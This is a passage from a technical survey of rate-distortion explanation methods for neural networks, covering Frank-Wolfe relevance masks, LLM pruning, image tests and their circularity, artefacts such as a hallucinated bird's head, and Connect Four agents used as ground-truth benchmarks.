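There are d! orderings, so this problem also needs a relaxation, which replaces permutation matrices with doubly stochastic matrices. These have non-negative entries, and each row and column sums to 1. They form a convex set, the Birkhoff polytope, whose corners are exactly the permutation matrices. For example, averaging the permutation matrices for the orderings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 gives a doubly stochastic matrix whose mask is (½, ½, 0) for k = 1 and (1, 1, 0) for k = 2.

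The oracle now has to find the permutation that gives each feature its own place with the smallest total score. The score for giving feature i place j is the sum of its gradient entries over the rates from j upwards, because the feature is part of the mask at all those rates. This is the classical assignment problem, which the Hungarian method solves in time proportional to d³. In these experiments, the method was faster and used less memory than general linear programming solvers.

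This direct search gave the best overall result in the relevance-ordering test on MNIST. But it minimises an average of the same distortions that the test measures, which gives it an advantage over methods designed for other purposes.

### Sampling the rates

For a digit image with 784 pixels, computing the exact gradient of the ordering problem requires the gradient of the distortion at 783 different rates. The stochastic variant of Frank-Wolfe uses only a random sample of these rates at each step. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta used 40, which reduces the work per step by a factor of about 20. They could also run the exact variants on MNIST, but the stochastic variant's orderings were better at rates between 20% and 80% of the pixels and about as good elsewhere.

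But the stochastic gradients are noisy. The solver can't reliably check whether a step has lowered the objective, so the stochastic runs used the basic step size without halving. A common remedy for noise is momentum, which averages each new gradient with earlier ones. The experiments covered six combinations of momentum and sample size. Momentum didn't help, and the sample size made almost no difference.

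The guarantees are also weaker. *Stochastic Frank-Wolfe for Constrained Finite-Sum Minimization* (2020) proves that, for one stochastic version applied to smooth sums, the expected gap keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, but it does not bound how long this takes when the sum is non-convex. Buzaglo and Kornowski prove that with noisy gradients, getting the expected gap below ε can take a number of gradients proportional to 1/ε⁴, even for smooth objectives. Halving ε then takes 16 times as many gradients, compared with 4 times when the gradients are exact.

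Sampling doesn't make the oracle any faster, so the ordering problem was too large for photographs. A colour photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the matrix would have about 23 billion entries and the Hungarian method would take roughly seven million times as long. Storing the matrix as a list of weighted permutations saves memory, but the table of costs would still need all 23 billion entries.

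However, all places between two neighbouring sampled rates have the same costs, so with 40 sampled rates this table has at most 41 different columns. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* leaves to future research whether a faster oracle could exploit the structure of these gradients.

### Where avoiding projections pays

Frank-Wolfe has a clear advantage for orderings. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta knew of no exact projection method specific to doubly stochastic matrices, and the running time of an existing approximate method depends on a quantity unknown in advance, so they did not run projected gradient descent on the ordering problem.

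The projection onto the k-sparse polytope is easy to compute: subtract the same number from all entries and clip the results to between 0 and 1, with the number chosen so that the entries then sum to k. With the first gradient from the example and a step size of ½, gradient descent moves from the empty mask to (1.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Subtracting 0.25 and clipping gives (1, 0.25, 0.75, 0), which sums to 2. The fastest known method takes time proportional to d, in theory less than the oracle's d log k, and the sorting version used in the experiments takes d log d. For a photograph, either version takes a few million operations, while a gradient through a network like VGG-16 takes billions, so avoiding the projection makes almost no difference to the total time.

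The two methods use the gradient differently. The projected mask (1, 0.25, 0.75, 0) reflects each feature's estimated benefit, whereas the first Frank-Wolfe step gives features 1 and 3 the same entry and feature 2 a zero.

Frank-Wolfe also saves some tuning, because its basic step size doesn't depend on the scale of the raw class scores, which have no fixed range. If a network's scores are ten times as large, the gradient of the distortion is a hundred times as large, but the oracle returns the same corner and the mask moves the same distance. In projected gradient descent, the same step size would move the mask a hundred times as far before the projection. Frank-Wolfe's stopping threshold still depends on the scale, because the gap grows with the gradient.

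In the relevance-ordering test, averaged masks from Frank-Wolfe did slightly better than those from projected gradient descent on MNIST, and clearly better on photographs at lower rates. Both methods minimise the same function over the same polytope, so the difference must come from where they stop. This difference may depend on the step sizes and the starting point as much as on the algorithm.

### How many steps it takes

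The running times are averages over 50 MNIST images and compare only variants of Frank-Wolfe. The computations for photographs ran in parallel on different machines, so their times are not comparable. At high rates, every variant reached the limit of 2,000 steps before the gap fell below 10⁻⁷.

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta considered this threshold very conservative. For one image of a six and k = 150, they compared the masks after 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps and saw no difference with any variant. They concluded that a few steps are enough and that an explanation takes only seconds. If 50 steps suffice, averaging 15 masks takes 750 gradients instead of up to 30,000.

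The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one digit at one rate, compared by eye. The mask may also have looked finished only because the halving rule had made the steps tiny. If the solver had halved its step ten times by step 50, the next 150 steps together could change an entry by at most about 0.014, too little to see in a heatmap. The gap distinguishes this from convergence, because it stays large if the solver has only slowed down. A user who stops early should check both the gap and the distortion of the rounded set.

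### The same polytope in language model pruning

Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe*, apply the same relaxation and oracle to a problem where the objective is convex. Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Their method, SparseFW, treats each layer separately. If W is the layer's weight matrix, X its inputs on some sample texts and M a mask with one entry per weight, the task is

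minimise ‖WX − (M ⊙ W)X‖² over masks with entries in [0,1] that sum to at most k

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The output of the layer is linear in the mask, so the squared error is a convex quadratic function. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, and the starting point has no effect on how good a solution the solver can eventually reach. Roux and colleagues show that after T steps the error is within a constant times k/T of the relaxed optimum, so twice as many steps halve the guaranteed error. For explanations, the mask passes through the whole network and none of this holds.

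Rounding the mask still makes it worse, even when the relaxed problem is convex. Roux and colleagues tracked the continuous mask and its rounded version on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The continuous mask got worse briefly because the first steps were large, then improved steadily. The rounded mask also got worse at first, as the entries moved away from 0 and 1, then recovered but never fully caught up with the continuous one.

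They also prove a bound on the rounding loss, but it is too weak to be informative at the sparsity levels they tested. For a row of d weights of which the mask keeps k and removes r, with k no larger than r, rounding adds at most 2Λ(k + √(2rk)) to the error, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the quadratic. But any mask that removes r weights has an error of at most rΛ. When the mask removes 60% of the weights, the rounding bound is about 2.2dΛ, while the error of any such mask is at most 0.6dΛ. The rounding bound is informative only if the mask keeps fewer than about 8% of the weights.

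The error of a layer is also only a stand-in for what users care about, which is how well the pruned model predicts text. This is usually measured by perplexity, where lower is better. Wanda, an older method, scores each weight by its size and the strength of its input. Compared with masks from Wanda and a refinement of it, SparseFW reduced layer errors by 20% to 40% on average, and by up to 80% in some layers. But when SparseFW was free to choose all the weights, its pruned models predicted text less well than Wanda's. With 60% of the weights removed from LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity was 22.47 for SparseFW and 21.53 for Wanda.

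Roux and colleagues got better results by always keeping the weights that Wanda rates highest and optimising only the rest of the mask. These fixed weights usually made up 90% of those the mask could keep. With the best fixed share for LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity fell to 17.97. With only half of the weights removed, it was 10.21, slightly worse than Wanda's 10.09.

*SparseSwaps* (2025) avoids the relaxation by starting from a 0/1 mask and repeatedly swapping a kept weight for a removed one, so the result needs no rounding. At 60% sparsity, the swaps consistently lowered perplexity compared with the starting masks. At 50%, 100 rounds of swaps reduced the layer error by nearly 40%, but perplexity rose slightly.

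## Image tests and the effect of random filling

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on, so a mask can't be checked against a correct answer. Macdonald and colleagues therefore tested explanations by their effect on the network. If a method ranks the right pixels first, restoring those pixels in an otherwise random image should quickly bring back the original score. Their relevance-ordering test, adapted from the older pixel-flipping test, has four steps.

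1. Sort the features by claimed relevance, breaking ties at random.
2. Start from a completely random input and restore the features to their true values in this order.
3. Along the way, record the squared difference between the current score and the original one.
4. Repeat this with many random inputs and average the results.

The averages form a curve of distortion against rate, and a good ranking makes the curve fall early. For the three-bit function (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3 at the input (1,1,1), restoring the bits in the order 1, 2, 3 gives distortions of 3/8, 1/4, 0 and 0 with zero, one, two and three bits restored. The order 3, 1, 2 gives 3/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 0.

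### Results for digits and photographs

Macdonald and colleagues ran the test in 2019 on MNIST digits and STL-10 photographs. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* later repeated it on the same two networks. In both papers, the random values came from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data.

| | MNIST | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 784 | 150,528 |
| Network | three convolutional and two fully connected layers | VGG-16 |
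| Accuracy on test images | 99% | 93.5% |
| Images explained | 50 | 50 |
| Random inputs per image | 512 | 64 |

Each point on the MNIST curve averages 25,600 runs of the network, and each point on the STL-10 curve averages 3,200. The error from random filling is therefore small, but the tests used only five images per class, so a different selection might shift the curves.

The 2019 experiments included seven other methods. Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition pass relevance backwards through the network using special rules. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around the input, and SHAP approximates Shapley values.

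On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for the masks of Macdonald and colleagues. For an image of a six, these masks highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, the distortion for their masks fell fastest at low rates but was not the lowest at every rate. Macdonald and colleagues had expected this, because their method marks only a few pixels as relevant. The other pixels have no useful ranking, so the mask can't guide the test once the marked pixels are in place.

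The later experiments also recorded how often the network still chose the original class. All the masks that minimise distortion clearly beat those from the other methods on both data sets, especially at low rates on STL-10.

- Averaging the masks for several limits came close to the best single-limit result at each rate. On STL-10, the averaged masks beat the penalised form from 2019 at every rate, whereas on MNIST the difference was small.
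- On MNIST, the direct search for an ordering did best overall.
- Frank-Wolfe's lead over projected gradient descent, slight on MNIST, lasted on STL-10 until the test had restored about 40% of the values.

On STL-10, the distortion did not fall steadily between rates of 30% and 70%. The paper attributes this to the largest limit, which was 50,000 values, only a third of the total. None of the averaged masks therefore had to rank the features beyond that point.

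### The test measures what the method minimises

The height of the distortion curve at rate k is the distortion of the k top-ranked features, which is nearly what the solver minimises. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* describes its variants by the part of the curve that each one optimises. Both papers still took the fast drop in distortion as a sign that their methods had correctly identified the relevant features.

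A win is still some evidence that the optimisation works. The solver used continuous masks and an approximate formula for the distortion, and either approximation could have ruined the ranking. The ranking still did well on these images when tested with actual sets of pixels and random samples.

The comparison with the other methods shows much less. Guided Backprop and LRP do not try to minimise distortion under Gaussian noise, so they unsurprisingly do worse at it. A fairer test would fill in the missing pixels with something other than the solver's noise, such as blurred or realistic content. If this changed the ranking of the methods, the original result would depend partly on the choice of noise. Even this test would not be enough if both kinds of filling produced images unlike the training data, because the network's scores on such images may have little to do with how it classifies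 photographs.

### A bird's head that was not in the photograph

In their 2022 work on Connect Four, Wäldchen and colleagues reported a case where this went wrong. Four Frank-Wolfe variants each produced a mask for a photograph of a bird, and in all four masks the selected pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph. A heatmap from sensitivity analysis of the same photograph had no such head.

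This is possible because the random values do not depend on which pixels the mask keeps. Suppose the mask keeps some pixels from a plain black area, where the photograph shows no shape. In the test image, noise surrounds these pixels, so they stand out as a black silhouette, and the solver can give it whatever shape raises the score. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.25, the average of a 10 by 10 patch of noise nearly always lies between 0.40 and 0.50. The average of a patch of kept black pixels is 0, so a network can easily detect the difference.

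A network whose input is five black-or-white pixels shows the same effect. It outputs 1 if pixels 3, 4 and 5 are all white, or if pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black. In every training image, pixels 1 and 2 have the same colour, so only the first condition can be met. The table starts from an image where pixels 1 and 2 are black and the rest are white, and gives the probability that the output is still 1 when we keep one pixel and fill in the others.

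| Pixel kept | Each free pixel filled by a coin flip | Pixels 1 and 2 always filled to match |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11/32 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 9/16 | 1/8 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 7/16 | 1/4 |

When coin flips fill in the other pixels, pixel 2 is the best single pixel to keep, although it played no part in the decision. If it stays black, pixel 1 can turn white by chance and complete a pattern that the image doesn't contain. With realistic filling, this can't happen, and the best choice is one of the three pixels that caused the decision.

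Wäldchen and colleagues call the bird's head a "superstimulus" and compare the mechanism to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause network errors. They expect that filling in from the true distribution of images, given the kept pixels, would remove the effect, because black pixels would probably get black neighbours. Their evidence is a visual inspection of published masks, illustrated with one bird, so it doesn't establish how often such shapes appear. It does show that the relevance-ordering test can't detect them, because a mask that forms a convincing bird's head restores the score quickly and so does well on the test.

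More generally, someone could make such explanations misleading by changing how a network behaves on off-manifold inputs without changing how it behaves on realistic ones.

### Noise, fixed values or realistic content

The simplest filling is a fixed value, such as black. It needs only one run of the network per mask, because nothing is random. However, a pixel that is already black then looks the same whether the mask keeps it or not, so the method can never mark it as relevant. For example, a network that recognises a black cat on a white sofa would seem to rely only on the sofa.

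Gaussian noise avoids this problem because a random value almost always differs from the true one. It is also easy to describe and doesn't require training a second model. However, almost every partly random photograph is off-manifold. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020) argue in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* that one then can't tell whether the score changed because the mask removed something important or because the network never learned a sensible decision boundary for such images.

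The third option is to use a generative model to sample plausible values for the remaining pixels from a learned distribution conditioned on the kept pixels. This would prevent the false bird's head, but *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* uses Gaussian noise because filling adapted to the data can hide how a classifier reaches its decisions. It cites Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), who treat feature relevance as a causal problem.

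To illustrate the objection, suppose that a loan classifier approves an application exactly when the income is high, and that in the data the postcode always indicates whether the income is high. If the filling follows the data, keeping only the postcode restores the right income level, so the decision never changes. The postcode is then a perfect explanation of size one, even though the classifier ignores it. If the features are filled independently of each other, keeping the postcode does not restore the income level, and the method correctly selects the income.

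With realistic filling, an explanation can also leave out features that the network uses. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a generative model that always draws a car when a traffic light is visible. The mask can then leave out the car, and the user can't tell whether the car was unimportant or just easy to guess.

Independent noise is better for finding which inputs the function uses, while realistic filling is better for finding which features are enough to settle the decision among inputs that actually occur. Independent noise works well when most combinations of feature values are plausible, as they may be on a form with a few unrelated questions. It is less suitable for photographs, because pixels depend so strongly on their neighbours that hardly any of the filled images resemble the data.

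### Filling in with a learned model

Heiß and colleagues tried realistic filling on two tasks, neither involving photographs. For the first, they trained one network to fill in missing parts of the frequency spectrum of short musical notes, and a second to distinguish the results from real notes. They used the filling network to explain a classifier of acoustic instruments. Training had not fully converged, but they judged the output satisfactory.

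They then looked for one mask per instrument that could keep or drop the magnitude (strength) and the phase (timing) of all the frequencies. For guitars, the mask kept the phase with a weight of 0.999 and dropped the magnitude. For strings, it did the opposite. For mallet instruments, both weights were low, at 0.005 and 0.217, because replacing the whole signal changed the raw score too little to outweigh the penalty on the mask. This problem of scale affects the penalised form in general, and realistic filling doesn't solve it.

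The second task shows how much the filling can affect the result. A network estimated radio signal strength across a city from an incomplete map and some measurements, and correctly drew a shadow behind a building missing from the map. Heiß and colleagues asked which buildings and measurements led to this. When they filled in all the unselected measurements with estimates from another network, the most influential measurements were those in the missing building's shadow. When they filled in only 2.5% of them and set the rest to zero, measurements just in front of the building became influential too. They present the two results as answers to different questions, one about dark areas and one about both dark and bright areas. A user who saw only one explanation would need to know the filling to interpret it.

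These experiments did not test whether realistic filling gives better explanations than noise. The method also requires data similar to the classifier's training data, which may not be available if the classifier is part of a larger software product.

There is some evidence that learned filling at least produces more realistic images. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) used a generative model to fill in removed parts of objects, such as an animal's head, in a data set of photographs with labelled parts. The filled images were closer to the original data set than images with the same parts masked out. This makes them more suitable for testing explanations, but the objection about cars and traffic lights still applies.

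### Masks on wavelets instead of pixels

Another approach keeps the noise but applies the mask to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as coefficients that each measure how much the brightness varies around one place, at one scale and in one direction. A few coarse coefficients can describe a large smooth area, while a sharp edge needs many fine ones. A sparse mask therefore produces a simplified picture with some sharp edges and large blurred areas, rather than scattered pixels.

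Kolek and colleagues called their version CartoonX. It minimises the penalised form of the problem, replacing removed coefficients with noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image's own coefficients at each scale. Judging by eye, they found that noise gave much more meaningful explanations than setting the removed coefficients to zero.

On 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, distortion fell fastest at low rates with CartoonX. The comparison is again circular, since the test used the noise and the kind of distortion that CartoonX minimises. The rates aren't directly comparable either, because 1% of the wavelet coefficients can hold far more of an image than 1% of the pixels. Kolek and colleagues pointed out that restoring wavelet coefficients in random order works no better than restoring pixels in random order. A stricter baseline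 would restore the largest coefficients first, as image compression does, because these preserve much of a picture without any knowledge of the classifier.

The explanations can also be hard to interpret. In one example, a network labelled a picture of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the man seemed to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggested that the network might associate diapers with babies and with the man's pose. They may be right, but the mask may also have blurred the dog into a baby because a baby raises the score for "diaper", which would be the same kind of error as the bird's head.

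### Measuring false edges

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, addressed such artefacts directly. Their method, ShearletX, replaces wavelets with shearlets, which come in long, thin shapes at many angles and so represent edges more efficiently. For a mask m on the shearlet coefficients, it solves

maximise E[class probability after filling] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖masked image‖₁

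The first penalty keeps the mask sparse. The second penalizes the pixels of the masked image, which removes blurred areas that do not help the classification. WaveletX is the same method with wavelets.

They define an artefact as an edge in the explanation that is not in the original image, and prove that neither method can create one in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. The proof for shearlets relies on the fact that, as the scale gets finer, the coefficients shrink quickly where the image is smooth and slowly at an edge. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so the coefficients shrink at least as quickly as before, and a smooth place can't become an edge.

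This guarantee has two gaps. It applies to the masked image that the user sees, but during the optimisation the network receives that image with noise in place of the removed coefficients. It also doesn't stop the mask from deleting real edges until the remaining ones form a new shape.

To test real images, Kolek and colleagues introduced a hallucination score:

HS = (edge pixels in the explanation that are not edge pixels in the image) / (edge pixels in the image)

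If an image has 10,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 200, the score is 0.02. They say few artificial edges are visible at about that level.

They compared four kinds of mask on 500 ImageNet photographs. Ordinary pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores. In one example, the mask for a photograph of a barn produced an artificial barn. Like the masks in the Frank-Wolfe experiments, these had continuous entries, random filling and no smoothness requirement, so the bird's head was probably not an isolated case. Masks that had to vary smoothly across the image had scores near zero, but they could mark only rough regions and often included irrelevant background. ShearletX and WaveletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but their worst scores were far below those of ordinary pixel masks.

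The same experiment supports the objection to circular tests. Kolek and colleagues also scored explanations on how well they keep the decision with little information. They divided the share of the class probability that an explanation retains by the share of the image's information that it retains, so an explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. When they measured information by entropy, the ordinary pixel masks scored highest, even though they had the most false edges. They disqualified these masks because of their hallucination scores. ShearletX beat the smooth masks and WaveletX on all three versions of this measure.

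ShearletX is slow because it has 49 coefficients per pixel, or about 3.2 million mask entries for a 256 by 256 image. An explanation took 54 seconds, compared with 8 for WaveletX, 12 for smooth masks and 0.3 for integrated gradients, a method that needs no mask. ShearletX also doesn't rank the coefficients it leaves out. When Kolek and colleagues restored shearlet coefficients in order of relevance, the class probability at first rose faster than with other methods' pixel rankings, then collapsed as the unselected coefficients were added in arbitrary order.

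## Tests where the relevant features are known

The image tests were largely circular, because they scored masks by the same distortion that the masks were chosen to minimise. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a task whose relevant features they already know and checking whether a method finds them. Macdonald did this in 2020 with a Boolean function written as a network, and Wäldchen and colleagues did it in 2022 with networks trained to play Connect Four.

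### A Boolean function written as a network

The 2020 workshop paper contains a numerical comparison of relevance maps as well as its hardness result. Macdonald expresses a Boolean function with known prime implicants as a neural network and examines which maps highlight them. The implicants follow from the formula, so the test doesn't depend on judgement about which features ought to matter.

The three-bit function (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3 is small enough to run such a test by hand. The last step of its ReLU network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), where a is the value of x1 AND x2, and b is the value of NOT x3.

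At the input (1,1,1), the only prime implicant explanation is {1,2}, so the decision depends on the first two bits. Sensitivity analysis does not show this. The last ReLU receives 1 − a − b = 0, where standard software sets the slope to 0, so the derivative for every feature is 0. At (1,1,0), the last ReLU receives −1 and the derivatives are 0 whatever slope is used at 0, so the heatmap is blank at both inputs.

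The Frank-Wolfe algorithm succeeds at (1,1,1). If the random values are fair coin flips, the gradient of the distortion at the empty mask is (−¼, −¼, 0). For k = 2, the oracle therefore returns the corner (1,1,0) at every step, and the mask moves towards {1,2}. The result is the same for k = 3, because the oracle selects only features with negative gradient entries.

At (1,1,0), where both {3} and {1,2} are prime explanations, the gradient at the empty mask is (−¼, −¼, −¾). With k = 1, the algorithm goes to {3}, the minimum explanation. With k = 2, the first corner contains feature 3 and one of the other two, a set that is an implicant but not prime. The algorithm doesn't find {1,2} with either limit. A fair score has to accept any prime explanation and cover the case where k is larger than the explanation's size.

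Three bits make an easy case. A hand-written network also has exactly the implicants of its formula, whereas nobody can list the implicants of a large trained network. Success on a hand-written network is therefore weak evidence of success on a large trained one.

Macdonald's 2022 doctoral thesis, *The Reliability of Deep Learning for Signal and Image Processing*, claims that the rate-distortion heuristic identifies the relevant features better than earlier methods. But the thesis's quantitative evaluation uses the rate-distortion definition of relevance, so this claim has the same weakness as the image tests.

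### Training agents on partial boards

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping red and blue pieces into a board of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. Wäldchen and colleagues chose the game because they could make partial inputs a normal part of training. Hiding random pixels of a photograph would work less well, since a network can often infer them from their neighbours. Neighbouring fields on a game board are less strongly correlated, and a random arrangement of pieces can still be a valid position if both players have the right number.

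Only the colours of pieces were hidden. The network receives three tables of zeros and ones, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the open fields. Hiding a piece's colour means setting the entry for its field to 0 in both the red and the blue table. The third table still shows that the field is occupied, so the legal moves can always be read from the input.

The agents learned by playing against themselves, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. The network outputs a probability for each of the seven columns and an estimate of the expected reward. It doesn't search through future moves, because the researchers wanted to explain the network by itself. At every turn in training, they hid a random share of the colours, between 0 and some maximum.

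| Agent | Share of colours hidden in training | Wins against a search program | Optimal moves predicted, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FI | none | 93.6% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 0 to 50% | 66.0% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 0 to 100% | 46.9% | 29 |

The search program chose its moves by simulating 1,000 games, and the optimal moves come from a game between two perfect solvers. All agents received the full board in these tests, so training on partial boards clearly made them weaker. PI-50 was still good enough that the researchers could not beat it. As they hid more colours at random, its play got worse fairly steadily, so the colours contain information that a good explanation method could select. The FI agent began as the strongest but fell towards random play because its training had included no hidden colours.

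### The objective for a single move

The explanations concern the move to which the agent gives the highest probability on the full board. For a set S of pieces, let v(S) be the probability of that move when the agent receives only the colours of the pieces in S. This is the characteristic function. The task is then

minimise (v(all) − v(S))² over all sets S of at most k pieces

For the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, Wäldchen and colleagues replaced the set with a mask that has one entry per field. They multiplied the red and blue tables by the mask and left the table of open fields unchanged. They ran the algorithm for 50 steps on each board.

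A hidden colour is set to 0, and such zeros also occurred throughout training, so no random filling is needed. One run of the network therefore computes the distortion exactly, without an average over random inputs or a Gaussian approximation. This removes two sources of error that affected the image experiments. If the masks still miss the relevant pieces, the cause must be the relaxation, the solver, the network's behaviour or the definition of a right answer.

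They compared the masks with Shapley values, which they estimated by adding pieces in random orders. Keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% probability took about 26,500 samples, so 50 Frank-Wolfe steps are much faster. They also restricted the samples to boards where the agent receives at least half of the colours, because PI-50 never trained with fewer. These partial Shapley values do not add up to the total change in the score, but they keep the other standard properties.

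### How often the methods found the winning line

The agent found a winning move in 99% of cases where one existed. The researchers let it play against itself and collected 500 final boards on which it gave at least 90% probability to a winning move. The correct answer was the three pieces that this move would complete into a line of four. For each method, the researchers counted how many of its three top-ranked pieces belonged to that line.

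Random guessing does badly on this test. On a board with 20 pieces, three random picks include at least two of the three line pieces only about 5% of the time, and none 60% of the time.

Partial Shapley values generally found at least two of the three pieces on at least 75% of the boards. The Frank-Wolfe masks were generally worse. With small k, they more often found either all three pieces or none, and with large k, their results were mediocre on most boards.

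Several fast methods did much better than either. Guided Backprop, LRP, the plain gradient and DeepShap (which passes approximate Shapley values backwards through the network) all found the line far more often than Shapley sampling did. None of them searches for a small set of features that preserves the decision.

### Why the masks missed the line

One cause, largely independent of the solver, is that masks with small k often selected pieces that suggest the right move for a different reason, as Wäldchen and colleagues observed. Suppose it is blue's turn, and the same field would complete a line for blue or for red. If the agent receives only the colours of red's three pieces, blocking red is still a good reason to play there. The mask then preserves the move with three pieces but scores zero out of three. With small k, a mask can include the pieces for only one of the two reasons, which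 would produce the all-or-nothing pattern in the results.

When k is large, the problem comes from turning the mask into a ranking. The solver usually gave many pieces the maximum entry of 1, and the researchers broke ties at random. Suppose ten entries equal 1 and all three line pieces are among them. The mask contains the whole line, but three random picks from the ten include at least two line pieces only 18% of the time. These ties arise because the objective doesn't penalize extra pieces until their number reaches k. Averaging masks for several values of k, as in the image experiments, would probably break many of them.

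The relaxation causes a third problem. In training, every entry in the colour tables was 0 or 1, so a piece that is 40% red is an off-manifold input even for these agents. With 20 pieces and k = 10, the solver can set the colour entry of every piece to 0.5, and the network may well respond as it would to the full position.

The researchers' observations fit this explanation. With the continuous masks as input, the agent almost always chose the right move. When the researchers kept only the k highest entries and set them to 1, it sometimes chose a different one. So the solver mostly succeeded at the continuous problem, and rounding undid some of that success, as in the constructed examples with four features. We can't tell from "sometimes" how much of the poor result this explains. Counting the boards on which rounding changed the move would separate these failures from cases where the rounded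 set preserved the move for another reason.

### Small sets hide more than training did

PI-50's training never hid more than half of the colours. Showing only k colours stays within this limit only if the board has at most 2k pieces. For k = 3, that means at most six pieces, which is the fewest possible before a winning move. On a board with 20 pieces, showing three colours hides the other 85%.

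When k is small, the solver therefore searches for sets that do well on boards unlike any in the agent's training, which is the problem the study set out to remove. This happens even if every mask entry is 0 or 1. Wäldchen and colleagues restricted the Shapley samples to avoid such boards but did not restrict the mask search in the same way, so the comparison with Shapley values is unfair to Frank-Wolfe when k is small. This may also explain some of the polarisation, because training did not determine how PI-50 should respond to three colours.

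Although PI-100 trained with every share of hidden colours, its output was essentially random on many boards when more than half of the colours were missing. Shapley sampling also did worse for both agents when it included such boards. The researchers think this is probably because a board with few colours often has no clearly best move. Training included a small reward for spreading the probability over several moves, but it was too weak to make the agent do so when it lacked information.

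So training has to include partial inputs and specify a sensible response to them. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each move. This target still makes sense when the agent has almost no information, since it can estimate a 50% chance of winning. For ordinary classifiers, they suggest adding an "I don't know" answer that is penalized less than a wrong one during training. Without such a response, a small set of features may preserve the decision by luck.

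### A tournament between explanation methods

The second test used explanations to play whole games. Each side had a masker and a player. The masker saw the full board, explained the move the player would make with full information, and passed the player the colours of the top-ranked half of the pieces. The player then chose a move from this partial board. Both players were PI-50, so the sides differed only in how they selected the colours. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

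| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Strongest | DeepShap, Guided Backprop, Frank-Wolfe |
| Weaker | gradient, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition |
| Weakest | SmoothGrad |

The three strongest methods did equally well. With 1,000 games, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain any large difference. The researchers got similar results when PI-50, seeing only the selected colours, played against itself with full information. As they hid more colours, the win rate fell more slowly when a better method had chosen which ones to show. They suspect that SmoothGrad did badly because its noisy copies of a board are not valid positions.

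Gradient and LRP beat the Frank-Wolfe masks at finding the line but lost to them in the tournament. This makes sense if many masks preserve the right move without containing the line. The tournament is also less demanding, because on a board with 20 pieces the masker reveals ten colours and their order doesn't matter. Boards with half of the colours shown are also closer to the boards PI-50 was trained on than boards with only three shown.

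This is still not a strong result for Frank-Wolfe. The method optimises for preserving the player's move, which is close to what the tournament rewards, yet it only matched DeepShap and Guided Backprop, which don't optimise for this. Wäldchen and colleagues regard the result as favourable to those two methods, which did well in both tests, and conclude that heuristics can outperform methods with a better theoretical foundation.

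Winning games is also an imperfect measure of a good explanation. If PI-50 would make a mistake with full information, a faithful explanation preserves the mistake, while a selection that happens to change the move may win more games. All the tournament results come from one network playing one game, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on photographs.

### Whether the three pieces are the right answer

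There is a good case for treating the three pieces as the relevant features, because together with the open field they make the move a win whatever colours the other pieces have. For a player that always takes a win, they are close to being an implicant. They fall short only when the other colours allow a second winning move, which even a perfect player could choose instead.

The blocking example looks weaker by this standard because the objective hides the remaining colours, whereas the definition of an implicant lets them take any value. If blue sees only red's three pieces, it should block. But if the hidden colours give blue a win in another column, a good player takes the win instead of blocking, and the test is right to favour the winning line. So those three pieces may not preserve the blocking move once the other colours are visible, and a mask can score perfectly on the Connect Four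 objective without containing an implicant in the strict sense.

The rules of the game establish why the move wins, but neither they nor a probability of 90% establishes why the network chose it. If six of the seven columns are full, only one move is legal, and the agent can determine this from the occupied fields alone. The smallest explanation of its choice is then the empty set, but if the move happens to win, the test still requires three pieces. Less extreme cases are possible wherever the shape of the position makes one column likely.

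The scoring can also be too generous. When the winning move completes two lines, the pieces of both count as correct. A method that picks two pieces from one line and one from the other scores three out of three, although its picks don't show a complete winning line.

One could check the ground truth on each board with two tests. The first is to keep the colours of the three pieces, recolour the others many times in ways that leave the position valid, and see whether the agent still makes the move. The second is to change the colour of one line piece and see whether the probability of the move drops. On boards that pass both tests, the network depends on the line. Applying the first test to a mask that missed the line would show whether it is another valid explanation, and only masks that failed would count as errors.

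### Benchmarks with planted shapes and watermarks

Later benchmarks return to images but construct them so that the relevant features are known. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) overlays tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, on noisy backgrounds. A network has to tell apart types and combinations of these shapes in four two-class problems, one linear and three non-linear. The tetrominoes' location serves as the correct explanation.

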